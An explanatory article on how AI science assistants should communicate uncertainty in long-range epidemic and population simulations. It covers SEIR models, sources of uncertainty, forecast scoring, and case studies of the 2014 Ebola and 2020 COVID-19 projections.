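# How AI science assistants should report uncertainty from long-range simulations

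## What is uncertain in a long-range simulation

A long-range simulation is a computer model that projects how a system will change over months or decades, such as an epidemic through the next winter or a country's population to the end of the century. Governments use these models to order vaccines, plan hospital beds and set pension rules. An AI science assistant is an AI system that builds, runs, interprets or summarises scientific models for a user. A health official might ask one how many hospital beds a region will need in March. The assistant chooses or writes a model, finds values for its inputs, runs it (often thousands of times with slightly different values) and summarises the output in a paragraph and perhaps a chart.

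Another competent modeller could have chosen differently at each of those steps, and the official usually sees only the paragraph. What the paragraph should contain depends on what is uncertain. An epidemic model is a convenient example because the basic version is small enough to write out in full.

### An epidemic in four compartments

The SEIR model sorts a population into four compartments. Susceptible people (S) can catch the disease. Exposed people (E) have caught it but cannot yet pass it on. Infectious people (I) can pass it on. Recovered people (R) are immune, and many versions count the dead with them. Three daily flows connect the compartments:

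- From S to E: β × I × S/N people a day. N is the whole population, and β is the number of people one infectious person would infect in a day if everybody else were susceptible.
- From E to I: σ × E people a day, where 1/σ is the average wait between catching the disease and becoming infectious.
- From I to R: γ × I people a day, where 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious.

The computer starts with a few infectious people, applies the flows, updates the four totals and repeats. Early on, almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially if each case infects more than one other person on average. That average is the reproduction number, which equals β/γ at the start of an epidemic. As S/N falls, infectious people meet fewer people they can infect, so the epidemic slows and then shrinks.

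Models used in practice add more compartments. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a model of the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan that had extra compartments for people without symptoms, unreported cases with symptoms, and confirmed cases. Population models have the same structure, with age groups as compartments and births, deaths and migration as flows.

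### What will happen, and what would happen if

The same model can be used to make a forecast or a scenario projection. A forecast states what will happen and is meant to include all known uncertainty. A scenario projection states what would happen if stated assumptions about the future held. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction and adds that forecasts usually stop at short horizons because human behaviour and new virus variants become so hard to predict further out.

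A forecast of hospital admissions, for example, has to allow for every plausible level of vaccine uptake, which widens its range. A scenario projection can instead assume 70 per cent uptake in one run and 80 per cent in another, and report a range for each. Those ranges leave out uncertainty about uptake itself, so an official who mistakes one of them for a forecast will think the future is better known than it is, even if the modeller made no error.

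Forecasts and scenario projections both rest on assumptions. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that a forecaster includes uncertainty about the assumptions in the result, whereas a scenario modeller isolates some of them and usually doesn't estimate how likely they are to come true. For example, nobody estimated the likelihood of each emissions pathway behind the major climate projections. A set of scenarios can become a forecast only if together they span the full uncertainty and somebody can give each a defensible weight. Whether a factor counts as an assumption to vary or a decision to compare also depends on the reader. Runge and colleagues point out that a national vaccine recommendation is a decision for the agency that issues it but an uncertainty for a hospital.

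The distinction also affects how to interpret a projection that turns out wrong. Either its assumptions did not come true, or the model would have been wrong even if they had. The model is at fault only in the second case.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Chance is the most familiar source of uncertainty. The flows above are averages, but a real infectious person might infect nobody, one person, or nine. Modellers capture this with a version of the model that draws each infection at random, so two runs with identical inputs produce different epidemics. The effect is large when there are few cases. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* examines outbreaks that are bound to die out, with every rate known exactly. Unless each case infects fewer than about 0.41 others on average, the standard deviation of the outbreak's final size is larger than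 its mean, so the final size is not even roughly predictable. In an epidemic with tens of thousands of cases, this randomness mostly averages out.

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values of the numbers fed into the model. The Wuhan study estimated the reproduction number on 16 January 2020 at 2.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.77. By 31 January the estimate had fallen to 1.05, with an interval from 0.41 to 2.39, so the epidemic could have been growing or dying out. Modellers usually address this uncertainty by running the model many times with values drawn from the interval and reporting the spread of the results.

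That remedy does not help with structural uncertainty, which means not knowing which equations or mechanisms describe the system. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* fits a growth curve whose shape depends on an exponent, p. Growth is exponential when p = 1 and quadratic when p = 0.5, which is far slower in the long run. After ten days of data, the interval for p ran from about 0.5 to 1.0, so the data were compatible with both. With 20 to 30 days of data, the estimate settled near 0.6. A modeller who assumed exponential growth on day ten would have had a decent fit, with no sign that growth might be slower.

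More data can at first make a simulation's predictions less accurate even as their ranges narrow. In *Bayesian Analysis for Inference of an Emerging Epidemic*, a study of the citrus tree disease citrus canker, predictions from the first three months of data had very wide ranges but followed the overall trend. As more data came in, the ranges narrowed and the predictions overshot the real epidemic by more and more, because transmission was slowing and the model had no term for that. The researchers tried adding a steady decline in the transmission rate, but they could not estimate it reliably until they had a year of observations, and by then the epidemic had already slowed. The narrowing ranges correctly measured how precisely the data determined the model's parameters, but not whether the model was right.

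Disagreement between modelling teams is one sign of structural uncertainty. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that, on almost every forecast date, some pairs of models had 95 per cent ranges that barely overlapped or did not overlap at all. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because teams can make the same mistake.

Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about the external conditions a modeller supplies as inputs, such as whether a government closes schools, whether people comply, or whether a new variant arrives. The review of COVID-19 models lists strong control measures and habits such as mask-wearing and more frequent handwashing among the factors that made the epidemic harder to predict.

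Which category an uncertainty falls into depends on how the modeller writes the model. The exponent p is formally a parameter, and the foot-and-mouth researchers could put an interval on it only because their model allowed the shape of growth to vary. Modellers cannot put an interval on a mechanism that they left out of the model.

### Deep uncertainty

Only some of these gaps in knowledge come with a probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, generally because the situation is too unusual to form such a group. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst but knows what proportion will, and can treat the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a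 factory has no comparable record to consult.

A manufacturer can always be asked for a probability, and Knight agreed that people form such estimates and act on them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he objected that these estimates have the form of a probability but lack the group of cases needed to check them. He also thought the difference between these estimates and checkable probabilities was one of degree, with every gradation between life insurance and a wholly unique decision.

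*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a book on long-term planning, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects the forces shaping the future, the probabilities of the model's inputs, or the value to place on the outcomes. Only the first two of these bear on a simulation's output. RAND, which published the book, still uses nearly the same definition on its page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. Lempert and colleagues proposed robust decision-making, in which an analyst looks for a plan that does reasonably well across a great many futures. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust under deep uncertainty.

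A forecaster can repeat and check the claim "There is a 5 per cent chance that next week's case count falls outside this range" fifty times a year. The claim "There is a 5 per cent chance that a variant escapes the vaccine by next winter" has the same form, but very little evidence supports the number. It may still be worth giving, because an official who gets no number may well invent a worse one. But an AI science assistant should make clear to the official that this number is much less well supported than the one in the weekly forecast.

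### How error grows with the horizon

Suppose a city has 100 cases, and there is too little data to tell whether cases are growing at a continuous rate of 10 or 13 per cent a day. After t days the city will have 100 × e^(rt) cases, where r is 0.10 or 0.13.

| Day | Growth of 10 per cent a day | Growth of 13 per cent a day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 2,000 | about 4,900 | 2.5 |
| 60 | about 40,000 | about 244,000 | 6 |
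| 90 | about 810,000 | about 12 million | 15 |

The difference in r stays constant, but the ratio between the two answers is e^(0.03t), which grows exponentially. Reporting "810,308 cases on day 90" in a summary would be false precision even though the arithmetic is correct, because the evidence doesn't support such an exact figure.

An uncertainty of three percentage points in daily growth is also modest. If people take three days on average to become infectious and stay infectious for five, the SEIR equations give a reproduction number of 1.95 for 10 per cent daily growth and 2.29 for 13 per cent. The Wuhan interval, 1.15 to 4.77, was about ten times as wide as the gap between those values. If the reproduction number stayed constant for 30 days, 100 cases would become about 170 at the low end of that interval and about 840,000 at the high end.

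Both curves in the table must eventually bend as the city runs out of susceptible people, since a city of two million cannot have 12 million cases. This limits some of the error. If nobody changes their behaviour, under the same equations the slower epidemic eventually infects about 78 per cent of the city and the faster one about 86 per cent, a small difference compared with a factor of fifteen. The final total can therefore be better known than the count on any given day, and an assistant that reports one range for "the size of the epidemic" leaves out something important if it doesn't say which of the two it means. However, people do change their behaviour, and the limit then gives little reassurance.

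In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted an epidemic model with an added compartment for people in lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the national lockdown. The model fitted past data well, but its 95 per cent range for the future ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in only 26 per cent of the runs. Spain did reach a peak around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the 26 per cent applied only to the earlier, looser lockdown.

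Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on complete, noise-free data generated by their own model, and the range of forecasts still widened quickly, so poor data were not the main cause of the uncertainty. The parameters behind the artificial data described an epidemic out of control, but the fit still left a 3 per cent chance that it was under control. Extra days of data did not always narrow the range either. Even with data from three weeks after the Spanish peak, the date on which cases would drop below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

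How fast error grows also depends on when the forecast is made. *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, includes a forecast from week 15 that put the peak at between 230 million and 283 million cases a week, because the model started with far too many susceptible people. Three weeks later, shortly before the actual peak, the same method gave 1.2 million to 1.9 million, which was somewhat too low for the weeks that followed. From the peak onwards, the forecasts were good.

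Human forecasters have the same problem. In *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, 12 volunteers with relevant expertise predicted the total number of cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, as it spread through the Americas. Fewer than a third of their predictions one week ahead came within 10 per cent of the true figure, and more than half of those ten weeks ahead were off by over 50 per cent.

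### Checking stated ranges against what happened

Forecasters usually express uncertainty as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. Coverage is the share of known outcomes that fell inside their intervals. Calibration is the broader property that stated probabilities match how often events occur. A calibrated forecaster's 95 per cent intervals contain about 95 per cent of outcomes, and their 50 per cent intervals contain about half.

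Most of the models in the study of Germany and Poland fell short of this. One entry's 95 per cent intervals for German cases contained seven of ten outcomes at one week ahead and three of nine at two weeks. Intervals can also be too wide. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) examined two models that forecast influenza in the United States a week ahead during the 2016/17 season. Their 80 per cent intervals contained 88 and 100 per cent of outcomes.

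Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster who gives an absurdly wide interval 19 times out of 20, and an absurdly wrong one the other time, has 95 per cent coverage and has told nobody anything. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, accordingly measured the sharpness of their Ebola forecasts (how narrow the ranges were) and their bias separately from calibration. The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u, an observed value y, and a the probability left outside the interval (0.05 for a 95 per cent interval), the score is:

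- the width, u − l;
- plus (2/a) × (l − y) if y is below l;
- plus (2/a) × (y − u) if y is above u.

A lower score is better. If the observed value is 200 cases, a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 160 has a width of 100 and misses by 40. Each case it misses by adds 2/0.05 = 40 points, so it scores 100 + 1,600 = 1,700. An interval from 40 to 260 contains the value, so its score is its width, 220. If the observed value had been 150, the narrower interval would have scored better, with 100 against 220.

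The factor 2/a rewards forecasters for reporting honestly. For a 95 per cent interval, the factor is 40. Raising the upper end by one case always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 40 points if the outcome lies above the interval. This improves the expected score as long as the forecaster believes the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best expected score comes from leaving 2.5 per cent on each side, which is the forecaster's true 95 per cent interval. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

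A single interval is a crude summary of what a forecaster believes, so Bracher and colleagues recommend asking for several, plus a median m, and combining them in the weighted interval score (WIS):

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all K intervals of (a/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½)

A US forecasting effort used 11 intervals, from 10 to 98 per cent. The same 11 appear in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026). *EpiFlow* (2026), which presents a system for forecasting disease from wastewater, uses the weighted interval score (WIS) and calls it the de facto standard in the field.

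The weight a/2 cancels the penalty factor 2/a, so each interval adds one point for every case by which the observation falls outside it, whatever the interval's level. If both forecasts in the example have a median of 110 and are scored on the median and the 95 per cent interval alone, the WIS is about 58 for the narrow forecast and 34 for the wide one, compared with interval scores of 1,700 and 220.

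Bracher and colleagues discuss a case in which this leniency determines which forecast ranks higher. Two forecasts of hospital beds have means of 60 and 80, the second with the narrower spread, and the outcome is 190. The first does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The second does better on the WIS, with 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), according to a *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), because its predictions were closer to the outcome. The closer forecast is arguably better for a hospital manager, but the WIS is a rather poor test of whether a forecaster takes extreme outcomes seriously.

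A good WIS is evidence of how a forecaster performs in the kind of situation where the score was earned. Weekly forecasts build up this evidence quickly, although weeks within one epidemic are not independent, while long-range projections build up hardly any. A forecaster whose 95 per cent intervals catch 95 per cent of outcomes has about a 60 per cent chance of ten independent hits in a row, compared with 11 per cent for one whose intervals catch only 80 per cent, so ten hits help to tell the two apart. A single hit has a probability of 95 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second, which barely distinguishes them. A projection of the world's population in 2100 can supply at most one hit for its headline number.

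Knight's difficulty would remain even with more outcomes, because a track record supports a probability only for cases of the same kind as those already counted. If no new variant appeared and no government changed its policy during the scored period, a model that handles those events well can have the same score as one that ignores them. The Spanish curves that flattened and those that kept climbing had both passed close to the data up to 29 March. Their scores on those days would have differed little, even though the curves implied opposite outcomes for April.

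## Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in early 2020: projections reported as single numbers

A headline number from a simulation can mislead for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Readers may mistake a conditional result for a forecast, the modellers may leave out uncertainty in the inputs, or the model may have the wrong form, which makes its intervals too narrow however carefully the modellers calculate them. Three well-known projections, one of Ebola and two of COVID-19, show these problems to different degrees.

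### The CDC's Ebola estimate

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone, where Ebola was spreading exponentially. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) used a spreadsheet model with compartments similar to the SEIR model's. The model divided patients into three groups. Those at home without effective isolation infected 1.8 other people on average, compared with 0.12 for those in hospital and 0.18 for those in safer conditions at home or in the community. Whether the epidemic grew or shrank therefore depended on how patients were divided among these groups.

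The researchers projected that if trends continued, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. This assumed no additional interventions and no changes in behaviour, such as fewer unsafe burials. They added in the abstract that the higher projections would become very unlikely as planned control measures took effect. The whole epidemic had about 28,600 reported cases, including those in Guinea, which the projection did not cover. That is about a twentieth of the lower figure and a fiftieth of the higher.

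The CDC kept the condition in its *Questions and Answers* (2014), published alongside the paper. But the announcement that Infection Control Today carried gave "a range of between 550,000 and 1.4 million cases" and explained only afterwards that the numbers did not account for the relief effort. "Range" was a poor word because the two figures were the same projection with and without the correction for unreported cases. A reader used to prediction intervals could have concluded that fewer than 550,000 cases was unlikely.

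The correction factor came from a single comparison in Liberia. The model implied that patients occupied 143 beds on 28 August, while experts estimated 320. The ratio is about 2.2, but the researchers used 2.5 for both countries. They warned that the true factor could change over time and differ between regions.

Uncertainty about the growth rate would have widened the range much more. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that Liberia's cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days. The data ended around 28 August, 145 days before 20 January. Over that time, doubling every 20 days would multiply Liberia's 1,550 reported cases by about 150, to roughly 240,000. Doubling every 15 days would multiply them by about 800, to roughly 1.3 million. Both figures leave out unreported cases and ignore the shrinking pool of people left to infect.

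The model's predictions for about two weeks after the end of the data were within 9 per cent of the reported cases in both countries, but the January figure was a projection almost five months ahead. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that limiting projections to periods such as three months might be more appropriate.

### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) projected about 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody acted. Their model, now known as CovidSim, simulates individual people who meet at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. In the model, 81 per cent of each population caught the virus when the reproduction number was 2.4.

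The two death tolls applied in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The researchers also called it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without government orders, so they did not expect 510,000 deaths even if the government did nothing. The report also projected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain under the best policy for slowing the epidemic, and between 5,600 and 120,000 over two years under various policies for suppressing it.

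Some early press coverage stated the condition behind the number. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) gave the figure of half a million deaths for an outbreak with no mitigating measures. About a week later, after Ferguson gave Parliament a much lower figure for deaths under the restrictions then in force, The Daily Wire, a US news site, reported that he had drastically revised the model. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, called this false and quoted Ferguson's reply that the estimate without those restrictions was still up to about 500,000. The Daily Wire had treated two results with different conditions as successive forecasts of the same thing. An AI science assistant can make this mistake less likely by always putting the condition in the same sentence as the number.

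The modellers' own wording contributed to the problem. The government web page hosting the report carries a warning not to interpret the results as a forecast, but Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, points out that the report repeatedly uses the word "predict". He argues that it presents raw model output as if it described the real country. The simulated Britain had no care homes or essential workers, and the report does not discuss how much such omissions might have changed the results.

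The headline figure also left out uncertainty in the model's inputs. Ferguson and colleagues did show how British deaths depended on the reproduction number, with 410,000 at a value of 2.0 and 550,000 at 2.6. The share of infected people who die was a larger source of uncertainty. They estimated it at 0.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 1.4, but did not use that interval to calculate a range for deaths. Deaths are roughly proportional to this share, so the interval alone gives a range from about 230,000 to 790,000. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) did publish a range for an unmitigated UK epidemic, of 250,000 to 470,000 deaths, which was entirely below Imperial's figure.

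### How CovidSim amplified uncertain inputs

In a sensitivity study published in 2021, researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland tested how strongly CovidSim's output depends on its inputs. The code had 940 input parameters. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers narrowed these to 60 that were worth testing and then to 19 for the main analysis. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range and ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing and school closures.

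Three of the parameters, varied one at a time, accounted for about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before cases isolated. An assistant could therefore cover much of the parameter uncertainty by naming these three inputs in a short summary.

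The researchers also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty, dividing the relative spread of the output (standard deviation over mean) by the average relative spread of the inputs. The inputs had a spread of about 20 per cent. Predicted deaths had a spread of 61 per cent in the first scenario and 39 per cent in the second, so the model amplified the uncertainty by factors of about 3 and 2. For the first scenario, Report 9 had given a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and their distribution included unlikely outcomes five to six times as high.

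These factors do not apply to the projection of 510,000 deaths, which assumed no interventions. Two of the three influential parameters describe interventions, so they would have no effect in that scenario.

Even the wider ranges did not fit the deaths the UK later recorded. The first scenario clearly predicted too few deaths, and in both scenarios the simulated epidemic grew too slowly at first. The researchers had varied the parameters but kept the model's structure and each scenario fixed, including the reproduction number and the thresholds for starting and stopping restrictions. They noted that Report 9 never claimed its settings would match the deaths of the following months. But an assistant that ran the same 3,000 simulations and reported only their spread would still have given its user too narrow a range.

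### IHME's death forecasts

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published its first US forecast in late March 2020. The university announced a projection of about 81,000 deaths over four months, with a range from 38,000 to 162,000, and warned that the pandemic would get dramatically worse if people relaxed social distancing. The range and the condition were easy to leave out when reporting the forecast. Nautilus (2020), a science magazine, opened a sceptical article by stating that 2,271 people would die on 15 April and that the toll would reach 81,114 by August. GeekWire, a technology news site, also printed 81,114. The last three digits of that number were meaningless because the top of the range was more than four times the bottom.

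By early August the United States had recorded more than 150,000 deaths, nearly twice the headline figure but inside the range. This is only weak evidence for the model, because it is a single outcome and the range was wide. Many states had also relaxed their restrictions by then, so the projection's condition had not held.

The daily forecasts for each state are a much better test. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's 95 per cent intervals for the next day's deaths with the deaths that states reported. The table gives the percentage of locations in each group on selected dates.

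| Date | Inside the interval | Fewer deaths than the interval | More deaths than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27 | 47 | 26 |
| 31 March | 33 | 16 | 51 |
| 1 April | 24 | 37 | 39 |
| 2 April | 49 | 29 | 22 |
| 4 April | 74 | 24 | 2 |
| 17 April | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 May | 45 | 47 | 8 |

Coverage improved in April mainly because IHME made the intervals much wider, not because the central predictions became more accurate. When a major revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, coverage fell sharply. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in New York State, where, for forecasts up to two weeks ahead, 45.7 per cent of outcomes fell outside the intervals from late March. Of the four models it compared, only the one from Los Alamos National Laboratory came close to 95 per cent coverage, and its first forecast was on 16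 April, too late for the main decisions.

Part of the trouble was the model's form. IHME did not simulate infection at all. It assumed that cumulative deaths in each place would follow a particular S-shaped curve, which makes daily deaths follow a bell curve:

daily deaths on day t = peak × e^(−k(t − b)²)

Here b is the day of the peak and k determines how quickly deaths fall on either side of it. Suppose daily deaths drop to half their peak after 10 days. Under the formula, they then fall to a sixteenth of the peak after 20 days and about one five-hundredth after 30. In an epidemic whose reproduction number stays slightly below 1, deaths that halve in 10 days fall only to a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 30. Johns Hopkins' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, a review of the IHME paper, notes that the method has trouble capturing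 slow declines and resurgences. KQED, a public broadcaster, quoted other epidemiologists who objected that the model had "no epidemiologic basis".

Chin and colleagues report that in late April IHME's model predicted that COVID-19 patients would occupy no intensive care beds in New York by mid-May, and that it underestimated bed use into early June. IHME calculated its intervals from uncertainty about the curve's parameters. No value of those parameters gives a long, slow decline, so the intervals could not allow for one.

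The misses one day ahead probably have an additional cause, since almost any smooth curve can get close to the next day's figure. Predicted deaths were too high for 30 March and too low for 31 March. That reversal looks more like an effect of irregular reporting, which the intervals also left out. Chin and colleagues found that five sources of death counts for New York disagreed substantially, and that one gave a negative number of deaths for 19 April.

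An assistant could detect the problem with daily reporting by checking coverage for a week or two. The problem with the curve is harder to see before the peak, when a bell curve and a curve with a slower decline may fit the data equally well. Comparing the result with results from models of a different form, as the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub later did, gives some protection.

### When a projection prompts action

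If a projection persuades people to act against the outcome it describes, it should not come true. The CDC defended its earlier Ebola estimates this way in January 2015, explaining in *Questions and Answers* (2015) that they had looked at what could happen if nothing were done. It added that there had since been new treatment units, home care kits and large changes in behaviour. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) reports that the country gained treatment beds in December 2014 and that new cases declined in many areas.

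The defence is sound in principle, but it can be made for any alarming projection, including one from a bad model. If a government acts and the disaster does not happen, the outcome is consistent with both a good model and a wildly pessimistic one.

Estimates of lives saved usually start from a projection, so they can't be used to check whether that projection was right. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) subtracts recorded deaths from Report 9's projected half a million and gets about 300,000 lives potentially saved in the UK. In 2020 a UK government paper used a different unmitigated scenario and credited restrictions with preventing up to 1.5 million deaths. The Scientist's *Counting the Lives Saved by Lockdowns—and Lost to Slow Action* describes another estimate of more than 3 million from a model by Ferguson and other Imperial researchers. If the projection of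 deaths without action is 200,000 too high, an estimate made by subtracting recorded deaths from it is also 200,000 too high.

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths if neither the government nor the public reacted, but a fair estimate of what government policy achieved needs a comparison in which people still protect themselves. Ferguson and colleagues thought such behaviour highly likely.

A better test is to rerun the model with what people actually did, without adjusting anything else to fit the outcome. If the model then reproduces the epidemic, its failed projection was probably wrong only about the condition it assumed. The CovidSim study came close to this test, since its scenarios resembled the UK's restrictions, and the fit was poor. For Ebola, the blog emptywheel (2015) argued that the CDC's projection with interventions had been remarkably accurate, given about 21,000 cases by 11 January.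 But Meltzer and colleagues had published several such scenarios. In one set, daily cases peaked at 1,335 if the response began in September and passed 10,000 if it began in November. With scenarios this varied, one could easily have come close by luck. The match would be stronger evidence if somebody showed that the share of patients in isolation had risen on the schedule the matching scenario assumed.

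A second test is whether an error appears before a government's reaction could have affected the outcome. Ferguson and colleagues put the lag between a new restriction and its effect on hospital cases at two to three weeks, so a government's reaction cannot explain an error in the first few days of a hospital forecast. Schroeder (2021) defends IHME in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, arguing that critics mistook a conditional projection for a forecast. He may well be right about the total for August. But two-thirds of the intervals for deaths on 31 March missed the actual number, and social distancing decisions made the day before did not change how many people died that day.

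Comparing places that acted at different times provides a third kind of evidence. If growth slowed everywhere in the same week regardless of when restrictions began, the projection's assumption of unchanged behaviour would probably have failed even without the restrictions. Researchers can also check inputs that policy hardly affects, such as the share of infected people who die.

Overestimates can also cause harm. New York discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes under a directive of 25 March. Chin and colleagues attribute this to the expectation that hospitals would soon run out of beds. They count more than 5,800 deaths in the state's nursing homes, but do not show how many of these the transfers caused. IHME published its first forecast on the same day as the directive, so the forecast is unlikely to have prompted it. But IHME's forecasts over the next week overestimated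 New York's need for intensive care beds on 1 April, and their intervals missed the true number despite being thousands of beds wide.

### Why advisers give single numbers

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on limited data and unsupported assumptions. His main example, in the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018), is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed US laws would cost. The office gives a single figure for ten years ahead with no measure of uncertainty, even though the effects of new laws are hard to foresee. Manski argues that such analysts assume more than their data can support, though he does not accuse them of fraud.

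He distinguishes several forms of the problem, and two fit the COVID-19 projections well. In "dueling certitudes", analysts reach contradictory predictions from different assumptions. In March 2020 an American could read that the virus would kill 2.2 million people in the country or 81,000. Most of the gap came from different assumptions about how people would behave, which a reader could not learn from either number alone. In "conventional certitude", people accept a figure as true although it may not be. The projection of half a million British deaths has acquired some of that status as a baseline for counting lives saved.

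Manski says researchers do this because science rewards strong, novel findings and the public wants unequivocal recommendations. He speculates that budget analysts may also think members of Congress cannot cope with uncertainty, or may want to protect their own reputation for impartiality. Another motive in an emergency is to prompt action. Nguyen considers the view that this, rather than informing, is an adviser's job, and one frightening number may do it better than a range. The official who receives that number then cannot tell how much it reflects the evidence and how much it reflects the adviser's wish to persuade.

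If Report 9 had given a range of 230,000 to 790,000 deaths, the government would have had much the same reason to act. Ferguson and colleagues found that the ranking of policies barely changed across the reproduction numbers and death rates they tried. Even with the best policy for slowing the epidemic and their more optimistic assumptions about critical care, patients would have needed at least eight times as many hospital beds as the country could provide.

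Manski's deeper concern is that people, who now accept official numbers at face value, may stop trusting them once enough prove wrong. Experiments can at least test the related question of whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. The Daily Wire episode suggests how trust can be lost even when the modellers' estimate has not changed. Ferguson's two figures were compatible, but a reader who had seen only "500,000 deaths" had good reason to think he had changed his mind.

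## The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Report 9 and IHME's forecasts each came from a single model, so an official who relied on one of them could be misled by anything its modellers had left out. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which researchers set up in December 2020, gives several teams the same scenarios and combines their results. Its organisers later compared nearly two years of these projections with what happened. Their evaluation provides unusually direct evidence of how well projections made months ahead perform when their assumptions hold, and of how much combining several models improves on using one.

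### How a round works

For each round, the organisers choose two axes of uncertainty and set two levels on each, which gives four scenarios. Round 6, for example, combined high or low vaccination with a more or less transmissible Delta variant. The organisers usually try to set the two levels so that the real value will fall between them. An axis can also be a decision, such as whether to authorise a vaccine for children.

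The round then has four steps:

1. The organisers settle the scenarios with health officials and the modelling teams, and publish the specification.
2. Between 4 and 9 teams independently fit their own models and run all four scenarios for 12 to 52 weeks ahead, depending on the round.
3. Each team submits 23 quantiles for every week, place and outcome (cases, hospital admissions and deaths). A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of not exceeding, so the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent quantiles are the ends of a 95 per cent interval.
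4. The organisers check the submissions, combine them into an ensemble, agree the main messages with the teams and publish a report.

Because the specification fixes the main assumptions, a large gap between two teams' results comes mostly from differences between their models. The specification also lets other people reuse the scenarios, and researchers have since given them to AI agents that build and run epidemic simulators.

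Howerton and colleagues report that the hub published its rounds an average of five weeks after finalizing the scenarios. From February 2021 to November 2022 it ran 16 rounds and published 14. One of the other two was a practice round, and the Omicron variant made the other obsolete before its release.

### Two ways of combining models

Suppose one model's 95 per cent interval for weekly hospital admissions is 100 to 200 and another's is 400 to 600. Averaging the ends gives 250 to 400, a range that neither model supports. This is quantile averaging, also called the Vincent average. The alternative is the linear opinion pool, which averages probabilities and keeps both humps. With N models and equal weights, the two methods are:

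- Quantile averaging: Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Q_N(p)] ÷ N, where Qᵢ(p) is model i's quantile for probability p.
- Linear opinion pool: F(x) = [F₁(x) + … + F_N(x)] ÷ N, where Fᵢ(x) is the probability model i gives to an outcome of x or less.

Both results have the same mean, but the pool is at least as wide. Its variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement between models widens it. If the two models in the example are bell curves, quantile averaging gives a 95 per cent chance of 250 to 400 admissions, while the pool gives about 1 per cent.

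The usual summary of a pool, its median and 95 per cent interval, can still hide separate peaks. Here the median is about 267 and the interval runs from about 108 to 584, which suggests a single broad peak around a value that is very unlikely under both models. An AI science assistant should instead report that one model gives 100 to 200 and the other 400 to 600, and explain which assumption causes the difference if it can find out.

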